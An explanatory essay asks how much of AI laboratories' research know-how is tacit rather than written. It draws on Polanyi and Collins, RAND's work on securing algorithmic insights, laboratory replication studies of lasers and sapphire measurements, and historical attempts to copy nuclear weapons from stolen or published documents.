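# Tacit knowledge and the limits of written protection for AI research insights

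## What is tacit knowledge, and which parts of AI research might be tacit?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, and in some cases cannot. Codified knowledge is recorded in a form that anyone can copy without the author's help: text, diagrams, formulas or code. Philosophers, sociologists and economists have argued about the boundary between the two since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly with laboratories and factories in mind. The boundary now also matters to the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because competitors and foreign governments want their methods. A thief cannot copy a researcher's judgement off a server, but a company cannot restrict access to that judgement as it would to a document. How much a company protects by securing its documents therefore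 depends on how much of the method is written in them.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who later turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started from ordinary skills. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and she can cycle well even if she believes a false explanation. Similarly, a witness knows a suspect's face far better than she can describe it. The British police of Polanyi's day had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 slides showing different eyes, lips and chins, and even then they treated the picture as only one clue among others.

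Polanyi explained this in terms of attention. Someone exercising a skill attends to a whole, such as staying upright or a friend's face, and relies on many particulars without attending to them. Switching attention to the particulars spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball.

Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the muscle movements in a skill, which might suggest that people can put the skill into words after all. But he replied that the cyclist knew how to ride before anyone studied her, and that a learner who has mastered every movement must still find the knack of combining them. He also accepted that teachers pass on skills, but argued that they can do so only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions, and in succeeding discovers something the teacher could not tell him. He thought the same of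 medical diagnosis, where students read the symptoms in a textbook but learn to recognise them at the bedside.

A political worry lay behind Polanyi's ideas. In 1935 he talked in Moscow with Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik theorist, and was appalled by the idea that a state should plan and guide research, as Holton (1992) recounts in *Michael Polanyi and the History of Science*. Polanyi's best-known formula, "we can know more than we can tell", appears in the introduction to his 1966 book *The Tacit Dimension*, shortly after he recalls that conversation. Planning also had prominent supporters in Britain, including the scientist J. D. Bernal, and in 1940 Polanyi and others formed the Society for the Freedom of Science to oppose it. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for the CIA's journal, Dennis explains how Polanyi's view of knowledge supported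 his opposition to planning: if the knowledge that science needs is so personal that no state can possess it, then only practising scientists can run science.

This origin calls for some care, because Polanyi wanted there to be knowledge that no outsider could seize. The claim that a ministry cannot seize a scientist's skill is very close to the claim that a thief cannot steal it, which may be true of only some techniques.

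### What nobody has written and what nobody can write

Harry Collins, a sociologist who had studied how physicists learned to build a new kind of laser, came to think that the word "tacit" covered several different things. His 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* distinguishes them, and *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to two reviewers of the book, briefly restates the distinctions.

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping it secret, or an expert may not mention it because they don't realise a newcomer needs to know it, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". For example, an engineer whose whole team shuffles its training data in a certain way will probably not tell a visitor about it, because to her that is simply how one handles data. She could write it down if somebody asked.

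Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Collins holds that people can in principle make this kind explicit too, by working out the mechanism or building a machine that does the same thing, but a cyclist still has to practise to learn to balance.

The third kind, collective tacit knowledge, belongs to a community. Taber (2013), reviewing the book in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, stresses how far this departs from Polanyi, because Collins locates such knowledge in society, and individuals draw on it as parasites do on a host. Collins argues that engineers can mechanise much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that standard belongs to the people who make and eat bread. He sees no way to write such knowledge out in full "as far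 as we can foresee", but does not rule out that some genius will manage it.

The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together, and they feel alike to someone who lacks them. People acquire each kind by spending time with somebody who has it. This is probably why the three were confused for so long. The confusion is a problem for anyone trying to protect know-how, because the kinds should leak in different ways. A spy can learn a piece of relational knowledge by asking one good question over dinner. A standard of judgement that a research group has built up over years should be much harder to steal, and the spy might have to join the group to acquire it.

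The boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge also changes over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the skill into a standard machine, so today's users need training on the machine but no apprenticeship with the inventor. Any list of what is tacit in a field is therefore accurate only for a particular date.

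### The economists' objection

Some economists doubted that the concept deserved its prominence. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) examined how economists used the term. They argued that much of what passes for tacit knowledge is merely not worth writing down. Writing takes an expert's time, and keeping the text current takes more. If the expected benefit is smaller than the cost, the knowledge stays in people's heads, but this doesn't show that it can't be put into words. On this view, somebody will write it down if the benefit rises or the cost falls enough.

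This is plausible for a fast-moving AI laboratory. If the team will replace a training system in six months, writing a careful manual for it might not be worth an engineer's time.

Collins can accept much of this argument. His category of relational tacit knowledge covers much the same ground, and he now places much of what the laser builders knew in it. He would not accept the argument for collective tacit knowledge, which no budget for technical writers would be large enough to put into writing. Polanyi's point about teaching offers a different reply, that every instruction leaves a gap the reader has to bridge, and further instructions on how to bridge it leave gaps of their own. Codifying more knowledge therefore reduces the effort left to the reader but doesn't eliminate it.

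That reply is right, I think most readers would agree, but it proves less than it seems to.

How much protection tacit knowledge gives depends on how long a competent engineer needs to acquire it, ranging from none if it takes an afternoon to a great deal if it takes a year. Polanyi's argument provides no way to estimate that time, so the estimate has to come from evidence about particular technologies.

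The objection also matters less for theft than for the theory of tacit knowledge. Someone who copies every file on a server gets nothing that the staff left unwritten, whether they couldn't express it or were too busy to write it down. The reason matters if the thief tries other methods, because hiring or questioning one knowledgeable person may be enough if the only obstacle was the time and effort of writing.

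### How a laboratory makes a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Developing a model involves roughly five stages, although teams overlap them and often return to earlier ones.

The team first collects text from websites, books and computer code, removes duplicates and rubbish, and decides how much of each type to include. Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

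A model's architecture is the layout of the calculations that turn input tokens into a prediction. Most current models are based on the transformer, a 2017 design built around "attention", which calculates how much each token bears on the others. Some designs add a mixture of experts, which routes each token through only part of the network to save computation.

A full training run is too expensive for guesswork, so researchers test their choices on small models. They change or remove one element at a time (an ablation experiment) and fit scaling laws, which are curves relating a model's error to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. They use these curves to estimate which choices will still help at full size.

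Pretraining is the big training run, in which the model learns to predict the next token. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error, or "loss". People choose the hyperparameters beforehand, including the learning rate (how large each adjustment is) and the batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments). Engineers watch the loss as it falls and have to decide what to do if it suddenly jumps.

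A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to do both. The team trains the model on example answers, and then often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains it on human judgements of which of two answers is better.

For each stage, the table pairs something researchers would normally publish with something they would probably leave out. The pairs are illustrations and do not come from a survey of papers.

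| Stage | Likely to be in the paper | Likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Number of tokens and broad types of source | Sources that the team tried and dropped |
| Architecture | Number of layers and type of attention | Designs that failed |
| Small trial runs | The fitted scaling curve | Which small-scale gains the team distrusted, and why |
| Pretraining | Learning rate and batch size | What the engineers tried when the loss jumped |
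| Post-training | The training algorithm | How staff settled disputes over borderline answers |

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, put the computing cost of the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million and noted that the figure excluded earlier research and ablation experiments. A reader who has the settings of that final run has the outcome of a long search without a record of the search. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, compares DeepSeek's figure with an outside estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Hardware serves many projects, so the difference between the two figures is not the cost of the missing knowledge.

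Most of the right-hand column looks relational in Collins's sense. For example, a team could list its failed designs but has little reason to do so. Distrust of a promising small-scale result is a better candidate for a deeper kind of tacit knowledge. It resembles the diagnostic skill that Polanyi thought students acquire only at the bedside, and it may also be partly collective. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2026 argument by Collins and Thorne that scientists decide which papers to take seriously by drawing on collective tacit knowledge, which forms in conversation within small, closed groups of experts. A frontier laboratory contains such groups, but that alone does not prove that their judgement would be hard to write down.

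### Algorithmic insights

RAND uses the term "algorithmic insight" for what a laboratory might want to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define it as the novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or similar qualities. The definition covers both the idea and its practical implementation, at any point from pretraining to running the finished model. It excludes model weights, raw datasets, computing power and general knowledge that is already public.

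Such insights are valuable because they let researchers achieve more with the same chips. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights by six characteristics, four of which affect how hard an insight is to secure. The first is size. A prompting trick may take a few sentences to explain, while a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Access is the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs. Medium is where the insight is stored, such as a design document, source code, a slide deck or "just tacit knowledge in experts' minds". Observability is how much outsiders can infer about the insight from a product's behaviour. Any user can see that a model reasons at length before it answers, but users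 may be unable to detect a subtle change in training.

The remaining two, transferability and shelf life, affect how much an insight is worth to a thief. A transferable insight works on other models, hardware or tasks. An insight's shelf life ends when something better replaces it or somebody else finds it independently, which can take weeks or years.

Valuable ideas do not seem to be easier to defend, and the best ones may not be tacit enough to be safe. Participants in RAND's expert workshop thought a secret as compact as attention, the central idea of the transformer, could leak through an overheard phone call. However, the RAND researchers observe that a stolen training recipe helps only an actor with the computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. They do not try to quantify the effect of any particular theft, so it is unclear how much a shortage of talent would slow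 a thief.

A single recipe can also exist in several forms at once. The RAND team gives the example of one that exists as code, as internal documentation and as knowledge in its developers' heads. Each form can be attacked differently, by copying the code, stealing the document or drawing the developer into conversation. For this reason the team declines to match individual safeguards to types of insight, and its five security levels describe an organisation's defences as a whole.

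The three forms need not contain the same knowledge, either. Suppose a team finds it can save computing power by lowering the learning rate earlier than usual. The code contains the new rate and the step at which it takes effect. An internal memo gives the reason, with a chart comparing two runs. The developer who ran the experiments remembers a third run, which went wrong on a different mixture of data, and has some sense of what the loss curve looks like when the change is about to do harm. A rival with the code and the memo could repeat the original run on the same data and hardware, but to use the method with its own data and chips, it might also need what only the developer knows about how the change can fail.

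## How do laboratory studies show that written instructions can fall short?

Experimental physicists often try to build a device that another laboratory already has, working from that laboratory's papers. They are in roughly the same position as the rival with the code and the memo, except that they can usually call the people who wrote the papers. Harry Collins studied two such cases closely: a new type of laser in the early 1970s and a measurement on sapphire crystals in the late 1990s.

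### A laser that nobody built from paper alone

A Canadian defence laboratory first got a transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser, to work in 1968, kept it secret for two years and announced it in early 1970. Other groups had struggled to run gas lasers at high pressure because the current tended to arc through the gas instead of spreading evenly. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form and sent the current across the beam's axis. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days.

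In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to (*The TEA Set*, 1974). He later interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Nobody he spoke to had made the laser work from written sources alone (including journal articles, preprints and internal reports), although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Four of the twelve transfers of know-how he mapped involved somebody moving to another laboratory for a time. Two attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser failed.

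Contact did not guarantee success, however. Groups often came home from a visit, built a laser that failed, and had to visit or telephone again. Collins (1985) later wrote in *Changing Order* that some learners never succeeded, even where information seemed to flow freely.

One reason was that the hosts did not know which features of their own lasers mattered. One laser's success depended on the inductance of its transformer (roughly, how strongly it opposes changes in current), which people then thought was insignificant. A Canadian physicist spotted this only because of his earlier experience. In another case, the source laboratory supplied correct equations for the curved shape of the electrodes, but the equations did not include how much error the laser would tolerate, and the laboratory gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. One British group found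 this impossible, but another filed the shapes roughly from templates and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked. Collins thought the groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

Collins described another missing detail in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). People who had seen a working laser knew to mount its large, heavy capacitor on a frame close to the top electrode. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how long the wires should be, so someone working from it would naturally leave the capacitor on the bench. The wire to the electrode would then be too long, and its inductance too high, for the laser to work.

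Some of the gaps were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove that its authors have built the device, but never enough for anyone else to build it. British university groups, which saw each other as competitors, answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

### Measuring the ring of sapphire

A crystal rings when struck, and its quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q because these would add less noise to the signal. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Collins (2001) recounts in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match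 this, but nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999. He describes "some years of effort" in the West, so the attempts may not have lasted the full 20 years.

In 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q, but the Scots had seen how carefully the Russians worked and now believed the Russian results. They kept believing them through months of further failure. Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week's work the group measured a Q of over 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

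The method is easy to describe. The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and records how fast the vibration fades. Energy that escapes into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air lowers the measured Q, and the skill lies in reducing these losses. The Glasgow group said the main thing they learned was patience. They had been tempted to accept a Q if several runs agreed, whereas Checkhov would continue for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts, before he believed such a figure.

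### Five ways that knowledge goes unsaid

Collins drew on this case to list five kinds of knowledge that a visit can pass on. The list predates the three kinds in his 2010 book and describes laboratory work more closely.

Concealed knowledge is what people keep back on purpose, or omit because a journal has no room for it. The laser builders who volunteered nothing were concealing knowledge. Lack of space may explain why papers rarely report the vacuum used in trial runs. The Glasgow group used to pump air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before every run, while Checkhov took half as long and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement.

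The Glasgow physicists may have missed the importance of the thread's length because of mismatched salience, where an expert doesn't realise what a newcomer needs to be told. They hung their crystals on threads about as long as those in a full-size detector. Checkhov kept his as short as possible, which made the thread less likely to vibrate at the crystal's own frequency and drain its energy. A drawing in a book by the Moscow group did show a very short thread, but a reader could easily have taken the drawing for a schematic.

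Ostensive knowledge can be shown but not adequately described in words. The same book recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal, but words can't specify exactly how much. Too much grease lets the thread wobble, and too little makes it stick and slip. One Glasgow physicist judged the amount by looking at the band of grease on the crystal. Checkhov sometimes greased a thread by running it over the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the Scots found by trial and error that only some of them had the right skin for this.

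Unrecognised knowledge passes from expert to visitor without either noticing. The expert does something without realising that it matters, and the visitor picks up the habit. The laser's transformer would be an example, since a visitor could have copied the right one before anybody suspected that its inductance mattered.

Collins calls the last kind uncognised, because people can do something without knowing how, as when they form acceptable sentences in their native language. He did not think any of this knowledge passed between the Moscow and Glasgow groups, because they already shared the broad language of science.

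### From trained people to bought machines

A procedure that people once had to visit a laboratory to learn can become routine as more people learn it from each other, as scientists work out why it works and write that down, or as manufacturers build it into equipment. The cyclotron, a machine that moves charged particles in circles in a magnetic field and gives them an electrical push on each turn, became routine in all three ways.

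Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley developed the cyclotron in the early 1930s. His student M. Stanley Livingston tuned the early machines by inserting thin pieces of iron to adjust the magnetic field. In *The History of the Cyclotron*, he calls this a "somewhat mysterious technique". Livingston left in 1934 as the group's "first missionary" and built a cyclotron at Cornell in one year. British visitors to Berkeley went home and built machines in Cambridge, Liverpool and Birmingham, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *The Headmaster and His School*. Japanese physicists copied every detail they had seen, including the makeshift repairs, which is sensible when a builder can't tell which details matter. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot tried to build a cyclotron alone, got the magnet design wrong and needed help from Berkeley.

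Dennis draws the strong conclusion from this history that, despite the group's many papers, only people who had already built a cyclotron could build one elsewhere. The evidence from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is weaker. Almost all the cyclotron laboratories of 1939 had a direct tie to Berkeley, but newcomers would probably have sought such a tie with the leading laboratory even if they could have managed without it.

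The know-how was also becoming easier to write down. By the late 1930s, a Berkeley physicist's calculations had explained much of how the cyclotron worked, and a mechanical engineer had introduced proper engineering standards. Hospitals can now buy cyclotrons. The International Atomic Energy Agency has counted more than 1,200 in operation worldwide, and in a directory it attributes the growth in numbers partly to compact, user-friendly medical models.

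PCR, a method for copying DNA, took a similar path. It once depended on technicians with "golden hands", and buying it did not remove every difficulty. For *The dissemination, standardization and routinization of a molecular biological technique*, Jordan and Lynch (1998) interviewed scientists, managers, technicians and forensic workers who used PCR. It was a stable, standard product in many settings but remained an "often problematic procedure" in others. Standard tools may likewise have moved some of the skill in AI research into software, though people who buy those tools may still have something to learn.

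### Other explanations for a failed copy

In these cases, observers infer that a group gained tacit knowledge through personal contact because it could not repeat a result until it worked with someone who could. But the group might have had poor materials or given up too soon, or the original result might have been wrong. Visitors can bring materials as well as knowledge. Checkhov brought a new crystal in 1999, and he supplied the fine Chinese silk thread that replaced Glasgow's steel piano wire.

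Differences in the sapphire itself could well have explained differences in results. Western physicists wondered whether the Russians had special crystals developed for military purposes, and the Russians did not correct them. Everyone was misled about one crystal, which Checkhov had left in Glasgow after his first visit. The group there spent three weeks trying 20 different suspensions with it without getting a Q above about 20 million. When they told him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. An observer who left before he checked could have blamed the failure on missing skill.

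The Glasgow group also got a high Q from American-grown sapphire, so Russian crystals were not essential. Measuring one crystal before and after the training would have been a better test of whether skill or materials made the difference, but Collins reports no such comparison.

It is easier to rule out an error in the original work when success is obvious. Collins recalled in the interview with Physics Today that a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. Success with sapphire is less obvious, but most mistakes in measuring Q make the figure too low, because energy can leak away in many ways and is hard to add by accident. The low Western readings were therefore weak evidence against the Russian measurements. This check fails when scientists disagree about the right result. Collins met that problem with early gravitational-wave detectors, because physicists were still arguing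 about whether any of them worked.

Effort is much harder to separate from knowledge, since part of what a learner needs to know is how long to keep trying. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up. Their failure proves little because they may have given up too soon, especially as another scientist told Collins that large lasers might work one day in five. Collins suggests that papers should report how many months and runs the first success took, and how many a new sample takes now. A similar record from people trying to copy the work would help an observer judge their failure. Low effort is a less likely explanation when a government badly wants the result, as some have wanted nuclear weapons.

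Failure with a poor description doesn't show that a full one would also fail, and some of the laser builders thought the early articles more misleading than helpful. A later article was far more detailed, with scale drawings, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool. An American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it. This could have been a fair test of written instructions, but the group began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances, and after the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins published before the outcome was known.

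Collins found the British laboratories by asking each one to name others, a method that could miss a group working alone from the literature. He therefore also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, and searched grant applications and citations. These three checks found three, four and one laboratories respectively, all of which he already knew about. If an isolated group was as easy to find as the seven he knew about, and the checks were independent, all three would still have missed it about one time in five.

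Some groups managed with little or no help. Britain's leading TEA laser laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. Collins notes that in July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported independently repeating the Russian sapphire results, using tungsten wire. Personal contact may have saved the Glasgow group a great deal of time, but nobody knows how much, because no comparable group carried on without visits.

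The Stanford measurement is the best evidence that the visits passed on a skill. A physicist whose group had failed for months could now get a high Q in a different laboratory, on an American crystal and without his teacher. He had learned something his group had not learned from the Russians' publications. Much of it could still be written down once someone had noticed it, and Collins's article describes the short threads, the quicker pumping and both ways of applying the grease.

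## Did written bomb secrets let other countries copy the bomb?

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a description and detailed diagram of the bomb that the United States would test the following month. Soviet designers set out to copy it, and Stalin gave their work top priority. Copying it still took them about four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

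MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, attributed such delays partly to knowledge that bomb designers have but documents leave out. They argued that if design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, this knowledge would die out, and a country that wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent them, even if it had kept the drawings.

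MacKenzie later reprinted the essay in *Knowing Machines* (1996). Its evidence comes mainly from the history of bomb programmes and from interviews with designers. The history can be used to test two predictions that follow from the argument. First, copying a bomb should take nearly as long as inventing it, because tacit knowledge should be about as hard to recreate as it was to create. Second, the copy should differ from the original, because the copiers have to work out the missing knowledge for themselves.

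### Four attempts to use another laboratory's design

The Americans had expected the design work to be easy. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised a colleague not to join Los Alamos because he thought it would be obvious how to put a bomb together once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory, in the autumn of 1942, had room for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Much of the extra work was engineering that the physicists had thought trivial. But one of the worst surprises was a property of plutonium made in reactors, which anyone who knew about it could write down.

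The table compares four later efforts. The American project that they followed had run from 1942 to 1945.

| Programme | What it had in writing | Experienced people | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Fuchs's description and diagram | None from the American project | Successful test in 1949, about four years after the designers received the papers |
| Britain | A manual that returning scientists wrote from memory, and papers Fuchs had taken | More than 20 had worked at Los Alamos, but most moved to other jobs | Successful test in October 1952, almost six years after the decision to build |
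| Livermore (second American laboratory) | Los Alamos's diagrams and data | A small minority of the staff | Two failed tests in 1953, first success in March 1955 |
| Pakistan | A Chinese design, according to American officials | Unclear | Reportedly several years to master the design |

The Soviet case is the best-documented attempt to copy the bomb from paper. Yuli Khariton, who led the design team, asked for 70 people. An official questioned why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number. By his account, information from the spy Klaus Fuchs did not substantially reduce the experimental work, and the team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. Engineering caused more trouble than nuclear physics, and in 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer, General N. L. Dukhov, as Khariton's deputy. The finished bomb differed only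 slightly from the American one.

Khariton had an obvious reason to stress his own team's work, and repeating a calculation does not show that the first one was useless, since a team about to risk its only plutonium might well want to check a spy's figures. The papers also saved effort because, together with the official history the American government published in 1945, they gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had.

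Britain had written information and also scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, including William Penney, who led its bomb project. *First Waltz*, a history of Britain's first atomic bomb, credits him with both the formal knowledge and the know-how to teach a new team the essentials. The former Los Alamos scientists could list the bomb's components, but they had not been involved in all of the laboratory's work, and there were some manufacturing steps that none of them knew how to carry out. In 1944 planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 staff to cover both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had over 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

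Britain took longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, even though it had Manhattan Project veterans. We would expect the opposite if experienced people were the main thing a copier lacked. The veterans may still have helped, since Britain had less money for producing plutonium and other parts of the British state were slow to release skilled staff. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that personal contact makes copying quick.

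The British bomb also differed from the American one, as MacKenzie and Spinardi's second prediction requires, but some of the differences were deliberate. Penney changed the design in 1950 because his team worried about the safety of assembling the American version in flight. *First Waltz* attributes the British design to incomplete knowledge, the needs of British production and the engineers' wish to modify what they had. It also quotes a comparison in which the British bomb was quicker to assemble and safer to load. A copy can therefore differ from the original because its builders improved it.

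Livermore opened in California in September 1952. Its founders could read the Los Alamos documents, but the two laboratories were on bad terms, and working together in person was sometimes difficult. Livermore's first test failed so badly that it left the test tower standing. Its first hydrogen bomb test, in 1954, released less than a tenth of the expected energy.

The evidence on Pakistan is much thinner. American officials said China had given Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that China had tested successfully in 1966, and one reportedly remarked that a recipe does not guarantee a cake on the first try. Dennis, relying on news reports, dates the transfer to 1982 and adds that it included enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. He thinks it did little to speed up Pakistan's programme, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build what the drawings showed.

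### Was it skill or material that took the time?

Every country in the table had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a weapon, and producing the material usually cost far more than the design. At the peak, 45,000 people were building the American plutonium reactors. A country without plants to make the material has to build them, even if its designers know everything about the weapon.

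MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima. They say that making plutonium in the war-damaged Soviet Union took a massive effort, and that the lack of practical skills was "also important". They do not say how much of the four years each factor accounts for. In the longer essay, they decline to draw any conclusion of the form "it takes x months or years to design a nuclear weapon".

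The four-year delay could have come from missing skills or from a lack of plutonium. To separate the two, a historian would need to know when the Soviet designers could have built a working bomb if they had been given the plutonium. Their missing skills delayed the test only if the plutonium was ready before they were.

Livermore avoids this problem because it could draw on the American stock of material, but its failures have a different explanation. The laboratory chose not to copy Los Alamos, and its first two tests used an unfamiliar material that the designers hoped would make bombs smaller. Dennis blames the designers' inexperience and their ambition to make weapons completely different from those of Los Alamos. An experienced team might have seen that the idea would fail, or might have failed too.

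First tests in other countries suggest that novelty mattered a good deal. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every foreign programme's first test succeeded, including those of France and China, which had no significant contact with designers from an earlier programme. They call this evidence against a strong version of their own view. Those countries had spent so much on material that they had every reason to make the first test work, whereas Livermore was freer to experiment. Livermore's record shows that having another laboratory's documents does not make a group good at designing something new. It is weak evidence about copying, because Livermore did not try to copy.

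If the reports that China supplied both the design and some material are right, Pakistan would be the cleanest test. It is also the case outsiders know least about. Even if Pakistan did need several years with the drawings, nobody can say how many more it would have needed without them.

The pattern was different for the step from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. The United States took seven years, from 1945 to 1952, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five, China three and France eight. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge may matter less for this step than for a country's first bomb. The people they interviewed were also more confident that written knowledge was adequate for it. So some parts of a single technology can depend on unwritten skill much more than others.

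### What designers say they cannot write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists. They discussed only unclassified matters and asked how people designed weapons, not what features particular weapons had.

By the late 1980s designers relied on large computer programs, known as codes, typically with 100,000 to a million lines. The interviewees said the codes did not put most of the knowledge into writing. They described the codes as approximations that left out important parts of the physics and sometimes gave the right answer without anyone knowing why. A prediction within 25 percent of the measured result counted as "pretty good".

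Designers therefore needed what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a code to trust and how much a small change in a weapon would matter. For example, parts often got slight scratches during manufacture, and fully testing or throwing away every scratched part would have cost too much, so the factories sent reports to designers, who decided whether the damage mattered. Livermore's designers handled about 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system. One designer tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

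Designers also developed their judgement as a group. Senior designers taught younger ones by working beside them, and every design went through intensive review before production. One designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one in twenty proposals would reach a nuclear test. Newcomers learned from colleagues' objections as well as from experiments, and someone who had only the final designs would see little of either.

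Dennis reports that an American laboratory took roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that the country had only 50 such designers even at the height of the Cold War. In MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews, a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to "really train". One interviewee's estimate of about fifty good designers, however, is for the late 1980s, and the same account puts the peak at eighty, around 1976. Another interviewee counted about seventy in the late 1980s.

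Designers took ten years to master the sophisticated weapons of a mature laboratory. Those weapons worked so close to failure that small errors mattered, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that simpler designs are more forgiving. These figures therefore don't show how long a country without designers would need to build a bomb. Nobody at Los Alamos in 1943 had ever designed a nuclear weapon, and the laboratory tested one a little over two years later.

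The interviewees also had a motive to emphasise judgement. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and they had a good argument against it if people could learn judgement only through tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi checked for this bias as far as they could. They found that the minority in the laboratories who supported a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and that the computing specialists, who might have wanted to defend their codes, did not claim that the codes were enough. The designers therefore probably did not invent the need for tacit knowledge, though they may have exaggerated it.

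### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment, which came close to testing the opposite view. Its managers wanted to find out whether a few capable physicists with no access to secrets could design a credible nuclear weapon from published sources. "Nth country" was the analysts' term for whichever unknown country would get the bomb next.

The National Security Archive (2025), which has published the surviving documents, describes the experiment. The laboratory chose two recent PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could read only open literature, but they had computers and other unclassified technical support. The managers planned for one year, but the part-time work took about three and ended with a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. The physicists said their advantages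 over wartime Los Alamos included the large literature published since 1945 and the knowledge that a bomb was possible.

The managers let the physicists and the committee supervising them communicate only in writing, because the team might have learned from a committee member's surprised expression that it was on the right track.

After the physicists finished briefing government agencies, James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that access to plutonium and uranium, not scientific know-how, limited the spread of the bomb.

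This goes too far. Nautilus itself explains that when the physicists wanted to run a test, they wrote a description of it, and anonymous bomb designers worked out the result and sent it back. A real newcomer would have had to get the answer from its own experiments, including those that went wrong for reasons it did not understand. The three physicists were also unusually able. Frank placed them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same.

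Above all, the team did not "build" a weapon in any sense of the word, as the historian Alex Wellerstein objects in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment* (2012). He adds that someone who did would have had to assemble the whole device without being killed. The laboratory's managers judged that the design would work, but outsiders cannot check this because the government has withheld the report's conclusions about how practicable the design was.

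The experiment weakens one part of MacKenzie and Spinardi's case. Good physicists could apparently reach a plausible basic design without learning from a weapons designer in person, which suggests that this step does not require the ten-year apprenticeship. The experiment does not affect the part of their case about manufacture, where the Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble. Frank told audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer.

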